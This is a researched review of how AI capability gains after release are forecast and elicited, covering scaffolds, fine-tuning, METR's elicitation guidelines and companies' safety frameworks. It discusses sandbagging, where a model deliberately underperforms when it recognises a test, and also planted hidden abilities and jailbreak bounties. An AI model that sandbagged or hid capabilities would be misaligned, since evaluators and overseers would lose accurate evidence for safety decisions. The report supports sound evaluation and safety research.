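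The scaffold gave the model a command line, a Python shell and a file editor, and stopped it after 50 messages or 2 million tokens. The best public scaffolds typically used more computation and included knowledge of the benchmark. The 29-point gap therefore reflects both better software and more computation.

The forecast has two steps:

1. Fit a straight line from a model's release date to its rating on Chatbot Arena, a website where people choose the better of two models' answers. The line uses only models that led the field when they came out.
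2. Fit an S-shaped curve from rating to benchmark score, so that a steady rise in rating moves the score slowly near 0%, quickly around 50% and slowly again near 100%.

To check the method, Pimpale and colleagues used data from older models to predict the scores of newer ones on six question-answering benchmarks. The typical error was 9.5 percentage points, compared with 12.5 when they predicted scores directly from the release date. Some of these tests looked only two months ahead, so they are weak evidence of the error over a year.

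| Benchmark | January 2026, simple scaffold | January 2026, best scaffolds | 90% reached, simple scaffold | 90% reached, best scaffolds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 54% | 87% | January 2028 | March 2026 |
| Cybench (hacking) | 55% | 66% | June 2027 | December 2026 |

The last two columns show the effect of elicitation in terms of time. Better scaffolds would let agents reach a score of 90% sooner, by 22 months in software repair but by only six months in hacking, where Pimpale and colleagues thought people had put much less work into scaffolds. They also forecast that agents would match human experts on RE-Bench, a test of machine-learning research, around December 2026. The 95% interval ran from August 2025 to May 2033, too wide to help much with planning.

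The forecast for the best scaffolds was fairly accurate on software. Published eleven months ahead, it predicted a score of 87% on SWE-bench Verified for January 2026. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, scored 80.8% in the strong configuration that Gringras and Salahshoor cite, about six points below the forecast.

The forecast for simple scaffolds was probably much too low. In the leaderboard results examined by Hu and colleagues, a complex scaffold beat a minimal one by only 5.5 points with a strong model. If a minimal scaffold trailed by a similar margin in early 2026, it would have scored around 75%, about 20 points above the forecast. Pimpale and colleagues had expected the gap between simple and best scaffolds to grow slightly, from 29 points to 33, but it seems to have shrunk. That makes sense if developers were training models to do work that scaffolds used to do. Pimpale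 and colleagues had warned that their method might be too cautious because it ignored the new reasoning models.

Even an accurate forecast of this kind doesn't show how much a particular model will gain after release. The curve for the best scaffolds includes gains from both new models and new scaffolds, and almost every point on it comes from a different scaffold. Someone could correctly predict the best score in 2026 without knowing how high Claude 3.5 Sonnet would eventually score.

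### Extrapolating a technique across many models

In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) tried to predict the gain from individual techniques. Developers usually train only three to five sizes of a model, which is too few to fit a reliable curve, so Ruan and colleagues pooled 77 public base models from 21 families.

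The researchers first looked for a common scale for comparing models. Models that do well on one standard benchmark tend to do well on others, and a single weighted average of the scores accounted for nearly 80% of the differences in scores between models. Three such combinations accounted for about 97%. Within each model family, the main average rose linearly with the logarithm of training compute. Families differed in how efficiently they turned compute into ability, but the researchers could place them all on the same scale.

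For each technique, they then fitted two S-shaped curves, one for models with the technique and one for models without it. The distance between the curves is the predicted gain. Suppose the log-odds of success (the logarithm of the success rate divided by the failure rate) start at −4 and rise by 1 for each tenfold increase in compute without the technique, and by 2 with it:

| Tenfold increases in compute | Without the technique | With it | Gain |
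|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | 2% | none |
| 1 | 5% | 12% | 7 points |
| 2 | 12% | 50% | 38 points |
| 3 | 27% | 88% | 61 points |

In this invented example, a researcher who tested only the weakest model would conclude that the technique was useless, but one who measured the first two rows accurately could predict the other two.

Ruan and colleagues fitted their curves to 47 weaker models and tested them on 30 stronger ones, using mathematics word problems. The curves predicted the stronger models' scores well with ordinary prompting, with chain-of-thought prompting, and with a majority vote among five chains of thought. The benefit of chain of thought grew much faster with ability than the benefit of voting. Chain-of-thought prompting is a good test case because Wei and colleagues had used it as an example of a method that helps only large models. Researchers can detect a trend in small differences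 across dozens of models that they would miss if they only saw the method fail on one small model.

In May 2024 the researchers also published curves predicting performance on tasks that Wei and colleagues had labelled emergent. They checked the curves that September against 20 newer models, and the predictions held, even for Llama 3.1 with 405 billion parameters. They also predicted GPT-4's results on two collections of agent tasks from those of weaker models, but this evidence is thinner because the test set contained only GPT-4 and Claude 2 for one collection and only GPT-4 for the other.

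The method predicts a stronger model's result from that model's scores on standard benchmarks, so it works best once the model exists. It suits a developer who has just trained a model and wants to know how much a familiar technique will improve it. However, Ruan and colleagues did not cover fine-tuning or heavy use of inference compute, and forecasters cannot fit a curve for a technique that has not been invented yet.

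### Fine-tuning weak models to anticipate stronger ones

Models that have not reached the loss threshold that Du and colleagues described all score at chance, so their scores do not indicate where the threshold lies. In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024) found that fine-tuning these models on a task can give some indication. Fine-tuning made the ability appear at a higher loss, meaning in weaker models, and more fine-tuning data moved that point to a still higher loss.

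They describe a model's score as A × max(E − L, 0) + B. L is the model's loss, E is the loss at which the ability begins, A is how steeply the score rises as the loss falls below E, and B is roughly the score from guessing. They then fit E to the number of fine-tuning examples D, using E = k × (log D)^α + C, where k, α and C are constants. Setting D to the small number of examples in an ordinary prompt gives a prediction for models that nobody has fine-tuned.

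For instance, if α is 1, k is 0.05 and C is 1.7, with natural logarithms, the ability begins at a loss of 2.13 with 5,000 fine-tuning examples and 2.01 with 500. Extending the curve to a prompt with six examples gives 1.79. A developer whose best model has a loss of 1.95 would see it fail when prompted, but could estimate that the loss has to fall by another 0.16.

Snell and colleagues tested this on the open OpenLLaMA models. They fitted the curve to saved copies of a model with 3 billion parameters and checked it against models with 7 and 13 billion. All four predictions fell within 0.1 of the true threshold, in units of loss. They also left out the later copies to measure how far ahead the method could predict. It worked with 4.3 times less training compute than the ability required for the exam questions in MMLU and 3.9 times less for mathematics word problems, but only 2.3 times less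 for judging whether sentences were grammatical and 1.9 times less for common-sense questions.

Even the best of these results falls short of the roughly tenfold increase in training compute from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4. Snell and colleagues note that OpenAI had predicted performance at 1,000 times the compute, but only for abilities that smaller models already showed.

They also predicted when Llama 2 models would begin to solve APPS, a set of difficult programming problems of which every existing Llama 2 model solved less than 0.2%. From fine-tuning experiments, they estimated that the ability would begin at about 325 billion parameters, with a likely range of 250 to 500 billion. They could not check this because the largest Llama 2 model has 70 billion.

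More fine-tuning data can partly substitute for more pretraining, so fine-tuning a smaller model may already produce an ability that will seem to appear suddenly in a larger one. A developer can therefore use one fine-tuning experiment to anticipate what its next model might do and to learn what outsiders could do with its current one. Snell and colleagues leave open whether fine-tuning uncovers a hidden ability or speeds up its development.

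The method needs a test and suitable training examples, often at least a few hundred. Developers can write these for a known type of hacking task, but writing them for a long operation that combines many skills would be harder. Snell and colleagues also suspect that fine-tuning on a single task may work less well for agents.

### Estimating a yearly rate

Anyone who assesses the risk of publishing a model's weights needs to know how quickly people will improve the model. An early estimate, made for SaferAI's risk-assessment work, extended the survey by Davidson and colleagues into a trend over time. It measured improvement by compute-equivalent gain and treated performance as an average over tasks. Its contributors called their rates very rough and acknowledged that much of the work was guesswork.

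The rate of improvement matters because gains compound. If enhancements were worth a doubling of training compute each year, after three years a released model would perform as if it had been trained with 8 times as much compute. If they were worth a fivefold increase each year, it would perform as if trained with 125 times as much. These figures are only illustrations, but an assessor would need to treat the two cases differently.

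The contributors mainly concluded that the data were too poor for a good forecast, and that conclusion still holds. They asked for experiments on how enhancements combine and on tasks relevant to dangerous capabilities. Researchers have since run some experiments of both kinds, including Hu and colleagues' tests of separate scaffold parts and AISI's tests of larger budgets on hacking tasks, but few of the results are measured in compute-equivalent gain. A trend extrapolated from the older papers would also include gains that developers now build in before release.

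### Whether rankings survive a change of scaffold

Forecasting might be easier if a new scaffold raised every model's score by a similar amount, because tests in an old scaffold would still rank the models correctly even though the scores were wrong. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (Ndzomga, 2026) seems at first to support this idea. It uses data from eight benchmarks, 33 scaffolds and more than 70 model configurations to test whether agents' results on some of a benchmark's tasks can predict their results on all of them.

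In the most relevant test, Ndzomga left out every agent from one scaffold when choosing the tasks and fitting the prediction formula, then applied both to those agents. With the best way of choosing tasks on each benchmark, the predicted ranking had a correlation of 0.92 with the true one, and about 90% of pairs were in the right order. The unseen scaffold reduced the accuracy of score predictions more than that of rankings. Score predictions explained 65% of the variation between agents, compared with 90% when the left-out agent could share a scaffold with the others. On Online Mind2Web, a test of web browsing, they were less accurate than giving every agent the average score.

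One reason for the difference is that a scaffold can raise every model's score by a similar amount. If it turns scores of 40%, 50% and 60% into 55%, 65% and 75%, a formula fitted to the old scores will underestimate every model's score but still rank the models correctly.

However, the agents in the new scaffold still had to attempt the selected tasks. The study therefore shows that a shorter test can rank agents in an unfamiliar scaffold. It does not show that a ranking from one scaffold holds in another, though readers could easily take that from Starace's summary, which says that rank order stays stable when scaffolds change.

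*Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) tests the stronger claim directly by comparing how different scaffolds rank the same models on the same tasks. On a scale where 1 means full agreement, agreement between the rankings was 0.85 on CORE-Bench Hard, which asks agents to reproduce published research, but only 0.15 on Online Mind2Web. On that same benchmark, Ndzomga found rankings easy to predict and scores impossible to predict. The estimates are uncertain because they rest on few models and scaffolds, and the 95% interval for the 0.15 figure runs from almost 0 to 0.58.

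In Starace's own results, the order of the three leading models changed with the scaffold. On Level 2 of GAIA, excluding runs cut short by the software fault, GPT-5.5 came first in ReAct, Claude Opus 4.7 in the planner-actor-rater scaffold and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview in the planner-executor. Larger differences in ability persisted, with Sonnet fourth and Haiku last in all three scaffolds. In a much smaller test of 15 customer-service tasks, *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) found that GPT-4o tied with Claude Sonnet 4.6 in one scaffold and came last of three models in another. But Sonnet's score rose from 73% to 87% when one of its tests was repeated, so chance could explain the change in ranking.

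Rankings also work badly on the hardest tasks. When Ndzomga selected only those, the correlation with the full ranking fell to 0.64, because a task that every agent fails doesn't help rank them. Tests for dangerous capabilities often contain such tasks. For example, all the models that OpenAI compared with gpt-oss scored zero on simulated networks without hints, so the scores didn't indicate which model would succeed first with a better scaffold. Even a perfect ranking wouldn't show whether the best model had become dangerous.

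### Errors about progress as a whole

Forecasts of overall AI progress have mostly been too low. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, reviews a January 2026 forecast of METR's 50% time horizon for software tasks. Claude Opus 4.5 then had the longest horizon, at about five hours, and Cotra's median guess for the end of the year was 24 hours. By March, METR had estimated about 12 hours for Opus 4.6, which came out two and a half months after Opus 4.5.

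Twelve hours was still less than 24, but ten months remained. Time horizons had been doubling a little less than twice a year, and even at one doubling every seven months, 12 hours would become about 32 by December. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) gives a doubling time of four months for METR's original chart, and at that rate 12 hours would become about 68. Cotra, who had joined METR, raised the guess to over 100 hours. The 12-hour measurement was very uncertain, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR had few tasks long enough to challenge the model.

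Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scores a wider set of forecasts, including Todd's own from August 2025:

| Measure | Forecast for the end of 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 32% (Todd) | 40% by the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (programming) | 23% (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
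| Length of task completed 80% of the time | 3 hours (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
| Length of task completed 50% of the time | 24 hours (Cotra) | About 12 hours by February 2026 |

Todd had been more optimistic about both benchmarks than most forecasters. Superforecasters, people with excellent records of forecasting world events, underestimated progress the most, and AI experts did somewhat better. The leaders of AI companies, who had a commercial reason to predict rapid progress, were slightly too optimistic.

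Todd traces the errors partly to doubt that the faster progress since 2024 would last, and partly to treating benchmark scores as if they rose in a straight line. On a logarithmic scale, going from 2% to 4% is as large a step as going from 10% to 20%. The S-shaped curves that Pimpale and colleagues used allow for this. Todd corrected both mistakes by the end of 2025 and made more accurate forecasts afterwards, which suggests that much of the surprise came from poor methods.

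METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that these capabilities are also becoming harder to measure. METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks in November 2026. According to Newsroom America, progress continued exponentially, but METR's staff found none of the evaluations that models designed for them useful, and the models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Trends measured on tasks that software can check may therefore overestimate or underestimate progress on other work.

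### New models or better use of old ones

The jump that made Cotra revise the forecast came with a new model, and METR had found no advantage in commercial scaffolds over its own. So better use of an old model probably explains little of the forecast's error. In the mathematics results, it is harder to separate the effect of new models from that of better use of old ones. In McFadyen and colleagues' experiment, larger budgets added an average of 11.7 points on 12 FrontierMath problems, while the best score rose by 54 points in the nine months to September 2026. This suggests that most of the rise came from new models, but 12 problems are too few to estimate the share reliably.

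A proper split would require results for old and new models under both weak and strong elicitation. Suppose the scores were as follows:

| | Weak elicitation | Strong elicitation |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | 30% | 40% |
| New model | 50% | 80% |

Suppose a new model and better elicitation together raise a score by 50 points. Better elicitation alone adds 10, and the new model alone adds 20. The other 20 appear only when the two are combined, so they can't be attributed to either one alone. Real results often have this pattern, since newer models make better use of large budgets. AISI's tests of Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview on its 32-step network provide three of the four results needed to separate these effects, but not the result for Mythos Preview with a small budget.

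Todd expected progress from four sources: pretraining, reinforcement learning, longer computation and agent scaffolding. People can add to the last two after a model's release. But the forecasts that Todd scored gave only a total for all four sources, so even a perfect account of where the progress came from would not show how much of the forecasters' error came from underestimating new models and how much from underestimating better use of old ones.

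### Average gains and particular dangers

Models' average performance can be predictable even when their individual abilities are not. In a 2024 study cited by Pimpale and colleagues, David Owen could predict models' overall performance on the many tasks in BIG-Bench but not their performance on single tasks. Errors on individual tasks partly cancel out in an average.

Suppose a model solves 50 of 100 tasks, and a forecaster correctly predicts that a new scaffold will raise this to 60. If one of the 50 unsolved tasks is dangerous and is as likely to be solved as any of the others, the chance that it is among the ten newly solved tasks is 20%. The forecaster can therefore predict the overall score exactly and still not know whether the model will solve the dangerous task.

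The methods of Ruan and colleagues and of Snell and colleagues can do better because researchers can apply them to one chosen ability, but they have to name that ability in advance and have a test for it. Mathematics shows that naming it isn't always enough. In a December 2024 survey that Todd describes, more than 1,000 AI researchers estimated when AI would solve a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems. Their median answer was about 2054, and Todd's own estimate was a 7% chance by the end of 2027. According to Todd, AI seems to have solved a Millennium Prize problem in September 2026, and by October it had solved hundreds of other important open problems.

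## How safety testing allows for gains not yet seen

Forecasts of AI progress have often been too low, but developers can still design safety tests that allow for later gains. The rules that evaluators and companies write for themselves are evidence of what they expect. A company that sets a margin for better scaffolds foresaw that people would build them, even if the margin turns out to be too small.

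### METR's three kinds of failure

In 2024 METR published guidelines for estimating what a model could do after a moderate amount of further elicitation, without doing all that work first. The evaluator starts with basic fine-tuning and the best available scaffold, which must at least let the model reason in writing, use a command line, and handle tasks too long for it to take in at once. The evaluator then runs the model on practice tasks, studies why it fails, and improves the setup before running separate test tasks. How the evaluator treats the remaining failures depends on their cause.

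| Kind of failure | Example | Treatment in the final test |
|---|---|---|
| Spurious | The model refuses on ethical grounds, or a bug cuts off its instructions | Fix the problem and rerun, patch it and continue, or count the run as a success |
| Real | The model misunderstands a difficult technical concept | Try to fix it on the practice tasks, then count any that remain as failures |
| Tradeoff | The model checks each step so carefully that it runs out of tokens | Treat it as spurious, or work on it with the practice tasks and count any that remain as failures |

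Suppose a model passes 20 of 50 test tasks, for a raw score of 40%. Of its 30 failures, 12 are spurious, 10 are tradeoffs and 8 are real. Counting the spurious failures as successes raises the score to 64%, and counting the tradeoffs too raises it to 84%.

In the adjusted score, an ethical refusal counts as a success because a little fine-tuning would probably remove it. The score therefore includes a forecast of later gains, but only for problems with an obvious fix. METR's examples of real failures include the difficulty of fitting everything a model needs to remember from a long task into its limited context. Designers of later scaffolds have worked on this problem, with mixed results.

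A developer that tests its own model may prefer to count a failure as a real limit of the model, because that keeps the score low. METR therefore asks for a written explanation of every failed run, which an outsider can check against the transcript. If the score drops significantly after evaluators exclude or repeat some runs, METR treats this as evidence of gaming. Evaluators should also declare that they know of no easy way to improve the result dramatically, and that any safety margin they used is large enough. Ideally, another team would later try to beat the result, and someone would compare the projected performance with what the model achieved. If evaluators did this routinely, they would produce the record of predictions that published case histories lack.

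METR calls its recommendations "somewhat informed and reasoned guesses only". When it published them, it had not run a full evaluation this way or confirmed by experiment that the three kinds of failure behave differently.

### A margin below the danger line

Davidson and colleagues recommend a safety buffer for enhancements that people discover after the test. The developer would apply protections before the measured score reaches the dangerous level, by a margin large enough to cover the expected gain.

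Suppose a developer decides that a model able to solve 60% of a set of hacking tasks would be dangerous without strong protections. Its new model scores 38%, and each tenfold increase in training compute adds 20 points on this test. If later enhancements raise the score as much as a fivefold increase in compute would, they will add 20 × log₁₀(5), or about 14 points. The developer must then apply the protections to any model that scores 46% or more, which the new model doesn't. If the enhancements are equivalent to a thirtyfold increase, they will add about 30 points. The threshold is then 30%, and the new model already needs the protections.

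Davidson and colleagues found that the gain from a single technique typically ranges from five to 30, so their survey alone could not settle this case. The right buffer could be smaller than the survey implies, since developers now build in many of those techniques before release, or larger, since outsiders can combine techniques and invent new ones.

The buffer also has to last until the developer next tests the model and can act on the result. A developer that retests every three months can use a smaller buffer than one that retests every year.

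### Two claims that elicitation can support

Developers use elicitation to support two safety claims, that people won't be able to extract dangerous help from the model and that the model won't do something dangerous on its own after behaving harmlessly in tests. The same techniques serve both purposes, but the conditions for success differ.

In safety testing, a red team plays the part of real attackers. If the testers have more skill, time and computing power than the attackers and still get nothing dangerous from the model, the attackers will probably fail too. A large professional team can plausibly stand in for terrorists who work alone, but no team can stand in for everyone who will work on scaffolds and fine-tuning over the next few years. The result therefore holds only for the methods that exist at the time of the test, and the developer has to repeat the test as methods improve.

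Anthropic runs a bug bounty that pays people for finding jailbreaks, or ways around a model's safeguards. *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) describes the company's effort to build an internal method that would find at least as many serious jailbreaks as the bounty's hundreds of participants combined. Anthropic compared its automated system with bounties on its biological-weapons safeguards between April and September 2026, and declared the goal complete in October. The result is encouraging, but a system that is very good at finding jailbreaks may not be good at designing a scaffold that makes the model more capable.

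The claim about the model's own behaviour is harder to support, because some input in real use might bring out behaviour that the tests did not. For example, the model might deliberately do badly when it recognises a test, which researchers call sandbagging. A developer can respond by prompting a version of the model trained to help with any request. The developer then has to list the ways a model might underperform, show that this training would have removed most of them, and argue that the rest are unlikely.

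The developer can also fine-tune the model on the dangerous ability itself. This supports the claim if three conditions hold:

1. A model that would hold back on the test tasks would also hold back on the training tasks.
2. The training penalizes holding back.
3. The penalty actually removes the behaviour.

The first condition fails if the model holds back only on a few strategically important tasks that are missing from the training set. The second fails if the people who grade the answers or write the demonstrations cannot tell what the model's best work would look like. The third may fail if training is too inefficient to change the behaviour with the examples available. There is experimental evidence that the last two conditions can fail, since weak demonstrations often left much of the hidden performance unrecovered in the experiments with planted abilities.

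Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) bases its August assessment of misaligned models partly on the claim that they are "unlikely to have strong covert capabilities". Anthropic lists as limitations that these capabilities might be stronger than it believes, and that relevant capabilities might change suddenly with scale.

### The case that tests cannot rule abilities out

Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, argue that current kinds of testing, however thorough, could never establish an upper limit on a model's abilities. Nobody has a principled way to tell whether testers have elicited the best possible performance. A model that has several parts of a dangerous skill might also learn the missing parts from information in its prompt.

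On CyberSecEval 2, a hacking benchmark, GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited only 5% of the buffer overflows, a common type of software flaw. In a new scaffold called Project Naptime, the same model exploited 71% with one attempt and all of them with several. Even a safety margin of 30 percentage points would have been far too small to cover that gain. But such a large gain from one scaffold also suggests that the first test elicited the model's abilities poorly. METR's guidelines are meant to help testers catch such problems before they choose a margin.

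Barnett and Thiergart go further and say that when a test fails to find an ability, that is not, on its own, strong evidence that the model lacks it. How strong the evidence is depends on how good the test is. Suppose testers think there is a 30% chance that a model has a certain ability, and their methods would reveal it 90% of the time if it did. If they find nothing, the chance falls to about 4%. If their methods would reveal it only half the time, the chance falls to about 18%. The objection is most convincing when applied to the 90% figure, because nobody can measure it directly for an ability that a model acquired naturally. Tests on deliberately planted abilities give only a rough guide to it. Even a 4% chance may be too high if the ability could cause catastrophic harm.

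Barnett and Thiergart accept that tests could in principle be enough to assess the risk of misuse by people, because evaluators need to find only what attackers could find. Evaluators can have advantages over attackers, such as a version of the model without safety training and permission to fine-tune it. They lose these advantages if someone steals the weights or the developer publishes them. Barnett and Thiergart think current evaluations very probably miss some of what attackers could find. Their argument against relying on tests is stronger for a model acting on its own, which might use abilities that no human tester has managed to bring out.

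Barnett and Thiergart also criticise a different kind of safety buffer, the gap between an early warning ability and the dangerous ability expected to follow it. For example, a developer might expect a model to solve moderately hard hacking challenges some time before it can attack a company unaided. A better elicitation method could bring out both abilities at once, leaving the developer no time to prepare. They say the first versions of Anthropic's and Google DeepMind's safety frameworks discussed such a buffer explicitly, and OpenAI's relied on one implicitly.

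Goemans and colleagues prefer to ask what an actor with given resources could elicit from a model in a given time, which testers can answer without finding the limit of what the model can do. Wei, Stroebl and colleagues asked one version of this question in their $36 experiment. A developer could ask what a criminal group could elicit with $100,000 and six months, then give its own testers at least as much money and time.

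The approach works less well when the attacker is a government. Barnett and Thiergart note that a state's full capabilities are classified, so a developer can't be sure what resources to give its testers. Goemans and colleagues concede that even with this standard, developers may not be able to anticipate everything others could elicit from a model. They recommend watching benchmark leaderboards, code-sharing sites and social media for new methods, and reassessing released models when they appear. They think it is currently difficult to base important safety decisions on forecasts of the remaining gains.

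### What the companies have promised

Anthropic's policies show most clearly how one company's allowance for later gains has changed. The changelog in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) describes the earliest rules, and the 2025 version sets out the intermediate ones in detail.

| Version | Effort on elicitation | Margin for later gains | Retesting |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | 1% of compute | A sixfold buffer below the dangerous threshold | After three months of new enhancements |
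| May 2025 | Enough to match realistic attackers | Informal forecasts and some headroom, with no set size | After six months of new enhancements, or a fourfold rise in effective compute |
| July 2026 | No set standard | No set margin | No set interval for tests, but a Risk Report every three to six months |

(Effective compute is training compute adjusted for improvements in algorithms.)

In October 2024, Anthropic dropped the sixfold buffer and lengthened the interval between tests. It said that testing every three months had left its teams too little time to test thoroughly and improve their methods, and that the science of evaluations was not mature enough to predict how large the buffer should be. Both reasons are plausible, but in giving the second, Anthropic also admitted that it expected later gains and could not estimate their size.

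The 2025 policy even more explicitly required Anthropic to show that a model was unlikely to reach a dangerous threshold "absent surprising advances in widely accessible post-training enhancements". The assessment therefore had to account for ordinary advances. Anthropic left a margin in case someone stole the model in the months after testing, or modified it through the company's own fine-tuning products, but it called these effects very difficult to estimate. It measured the accumulation of new techniques in calendar time because it had no better measure of how much they added.

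Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026. The July version requires Anthropic to cover every publicly deployed model in its regular Risk Reports and to include evidence about each model's capabilities. The reports give the company a chance to reconsider old models, but it doesn't have to rerun the tests with newer scaffolds. It must also publish an extra analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model, but not when a new method makes an existing public model more capable.

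Anthropic said it was being less specific because it could not tell far in advance which evaluations would show that a model had crossed a threshold. In its assessment, *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the AI policy research organisation GovAI considers honesty about such limits better than promises that a company won't keep. But it points out that the new reports still depend largely on what Anthropic says about itself, and worries that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

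OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework in April 2025. According to *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, the company regards any single round of elicitation as only a lower bound on a model's capabilities, and plans to combine cheap tests with less frequent but more rigorous ones. In the *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI also says it is investing in better elicitation for areas it does not yet formally track. But *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* notes that the framework does not discuss the details of its capability tests, so outsiders cannot easily judge how demanding they are.

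A company can also allow for later gains without choosing a number, by deciding what to do when the evidence is unclear. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced the company's concern about Astra on the basis of several days of internal test results and expert judgement, without waiting for proof that the model had critical hacking abilities. Anthropic's 2025 policy had a similar rule that the company would treat a model as dangerous unless it could show otherwise. Such a rule does not help when a weak test gives a clear but wrong answer, because the testers are not left in doubt.

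Google DeepMind has made its promises about monitoring less specific. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) compares versions 2.0 and 3.0 of the company's framework. Version 2.0 listed the evidence the company would use after release, including misuse incidents and continued testing of its safeguards, while version 3.0 refers only to "post-market monitoring". Version 3.0 also replaces a promise to update the company's safety arguments with a statement that the company may do so if monitoring shows a need.

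Developers of the most capable general-purpose models can show that they comply with the EU's AI Act by signing a Code of Practice. The Code requires signatories to monitor their models after release, which Goemans and colleagues cite as an example of regulation moving beyond pre-release tests. Signatories must also give the EU's AI Office a safety framework that meets set criteria for managing risk.

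Stelling and colleagues scored the frameworks of 12 companies on 65 criteria in December 2025. Three of the criteria are about how well the companies allow for later gains:

| Criterion | Highest scores | Lowest scores |
|---|---|---|
| Accounting for post-training enhancements | Anthropic and Microsoft, 50% | Seven companies at 10% or less |
| Justifying that elicitation is thorough enough | OpenAI, 90%; Anthropic and Microsoft, 75% | Five companies at zero |
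| Setting how often to test | Anthropic, 100%; Naver, 90% | Seven companies at 10% or less |

Microsoft earned its score on the first criterion by promising to re-evaluate models at least every six months to see what progress in fine-tuning and tools had added. Naver, a South Korean technology company, promised to test every three months, or sooner if performance had increased sixfold. Anthropic's scores appear to be based on its older policy, and the policy as rewritten in 2026 probably wouldn't get a perfect score for test frequency.

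Stelling and colleagues scored only what the companies had written down, and a company may test more often than it promises or break its promises. But most of the 12 had made no written commitment to allow in any real way for better scaffolds or fine-tuning. Ten of them also scored 10% or less for monitoring changes outside the model, such as a fall in the cost of elicitation. Researchers had been documenting gains from scaffolds and fine-tuning for years, so a company that made no allowance for them should have known that they could occur.

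### Open weights and served models

A developer needs a larger margin if it can't act after release. Suppose that new methods add 5 points every six months to a model's score on the earlier hacking test, where 60% is dangerous. A company that serves the model from its own machines, retests it every six months and responds at once needs a margin of 5 points, so it can wait until the model scores 55% before adding protections. A developer that publishes the weights needs a margin of 30 points if people go on improving the model for three years. A model that scored above 30% at release would eventually become dangerous, and the developer could not add protections to the copies that people had already downloaded.

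Assuming three years of steady gains may be too pessimistic, since most people switch to a newer model long before then. But a developer can't count on every attacker switching. It also has to allow for extensive fine-tuning from the day of release, as OpenAI did in its worst-case tests of gpt-oss.

A company that serves a model can respond to a new method in several ways. Under its 2025 policy, Anthropic could block certain answers, make its monitoring more sensitive, switch users to a less capable model for some subjects, or withdraw the model. It warned that its safeguard tests might be impossible to pass if it released the weights or let untrusted users fine-tune a model without supervision, because fine-tuning easily removes safeguards.

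These options help only if the company notices the problem. It sees customers' requests, but the scaffold usually runs on the customer's machine, and an attacker can split a dangerous project into requests that look harmless. The company also has to keep testing old models after it has moved on to new ones, and few of the frameworks include a commitment to do so.

For open models, some of the monitoring could move to the companies that rent out computing power. A cloud provider might notice an unusually large amount of inference, for example from someone searching many programs for flaws. Goemans and colleagues consider this possible in theory but see serious legal, commercial and technical obstacles, particularly over customers' privacy. Misuse also might not need enough computing power to stand out, and a group that owned its hardware would escape such monitoring.

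The advantage of serving a model also depends on keeping its weights secret. Barnett and Thiergart cite expert opinion that determined states could already steal the weights of leading models. A thief would have the same freedom as someone who downloads an open model. A company that can't rule out theft therefore needs a buffer closer to the one for open weights.
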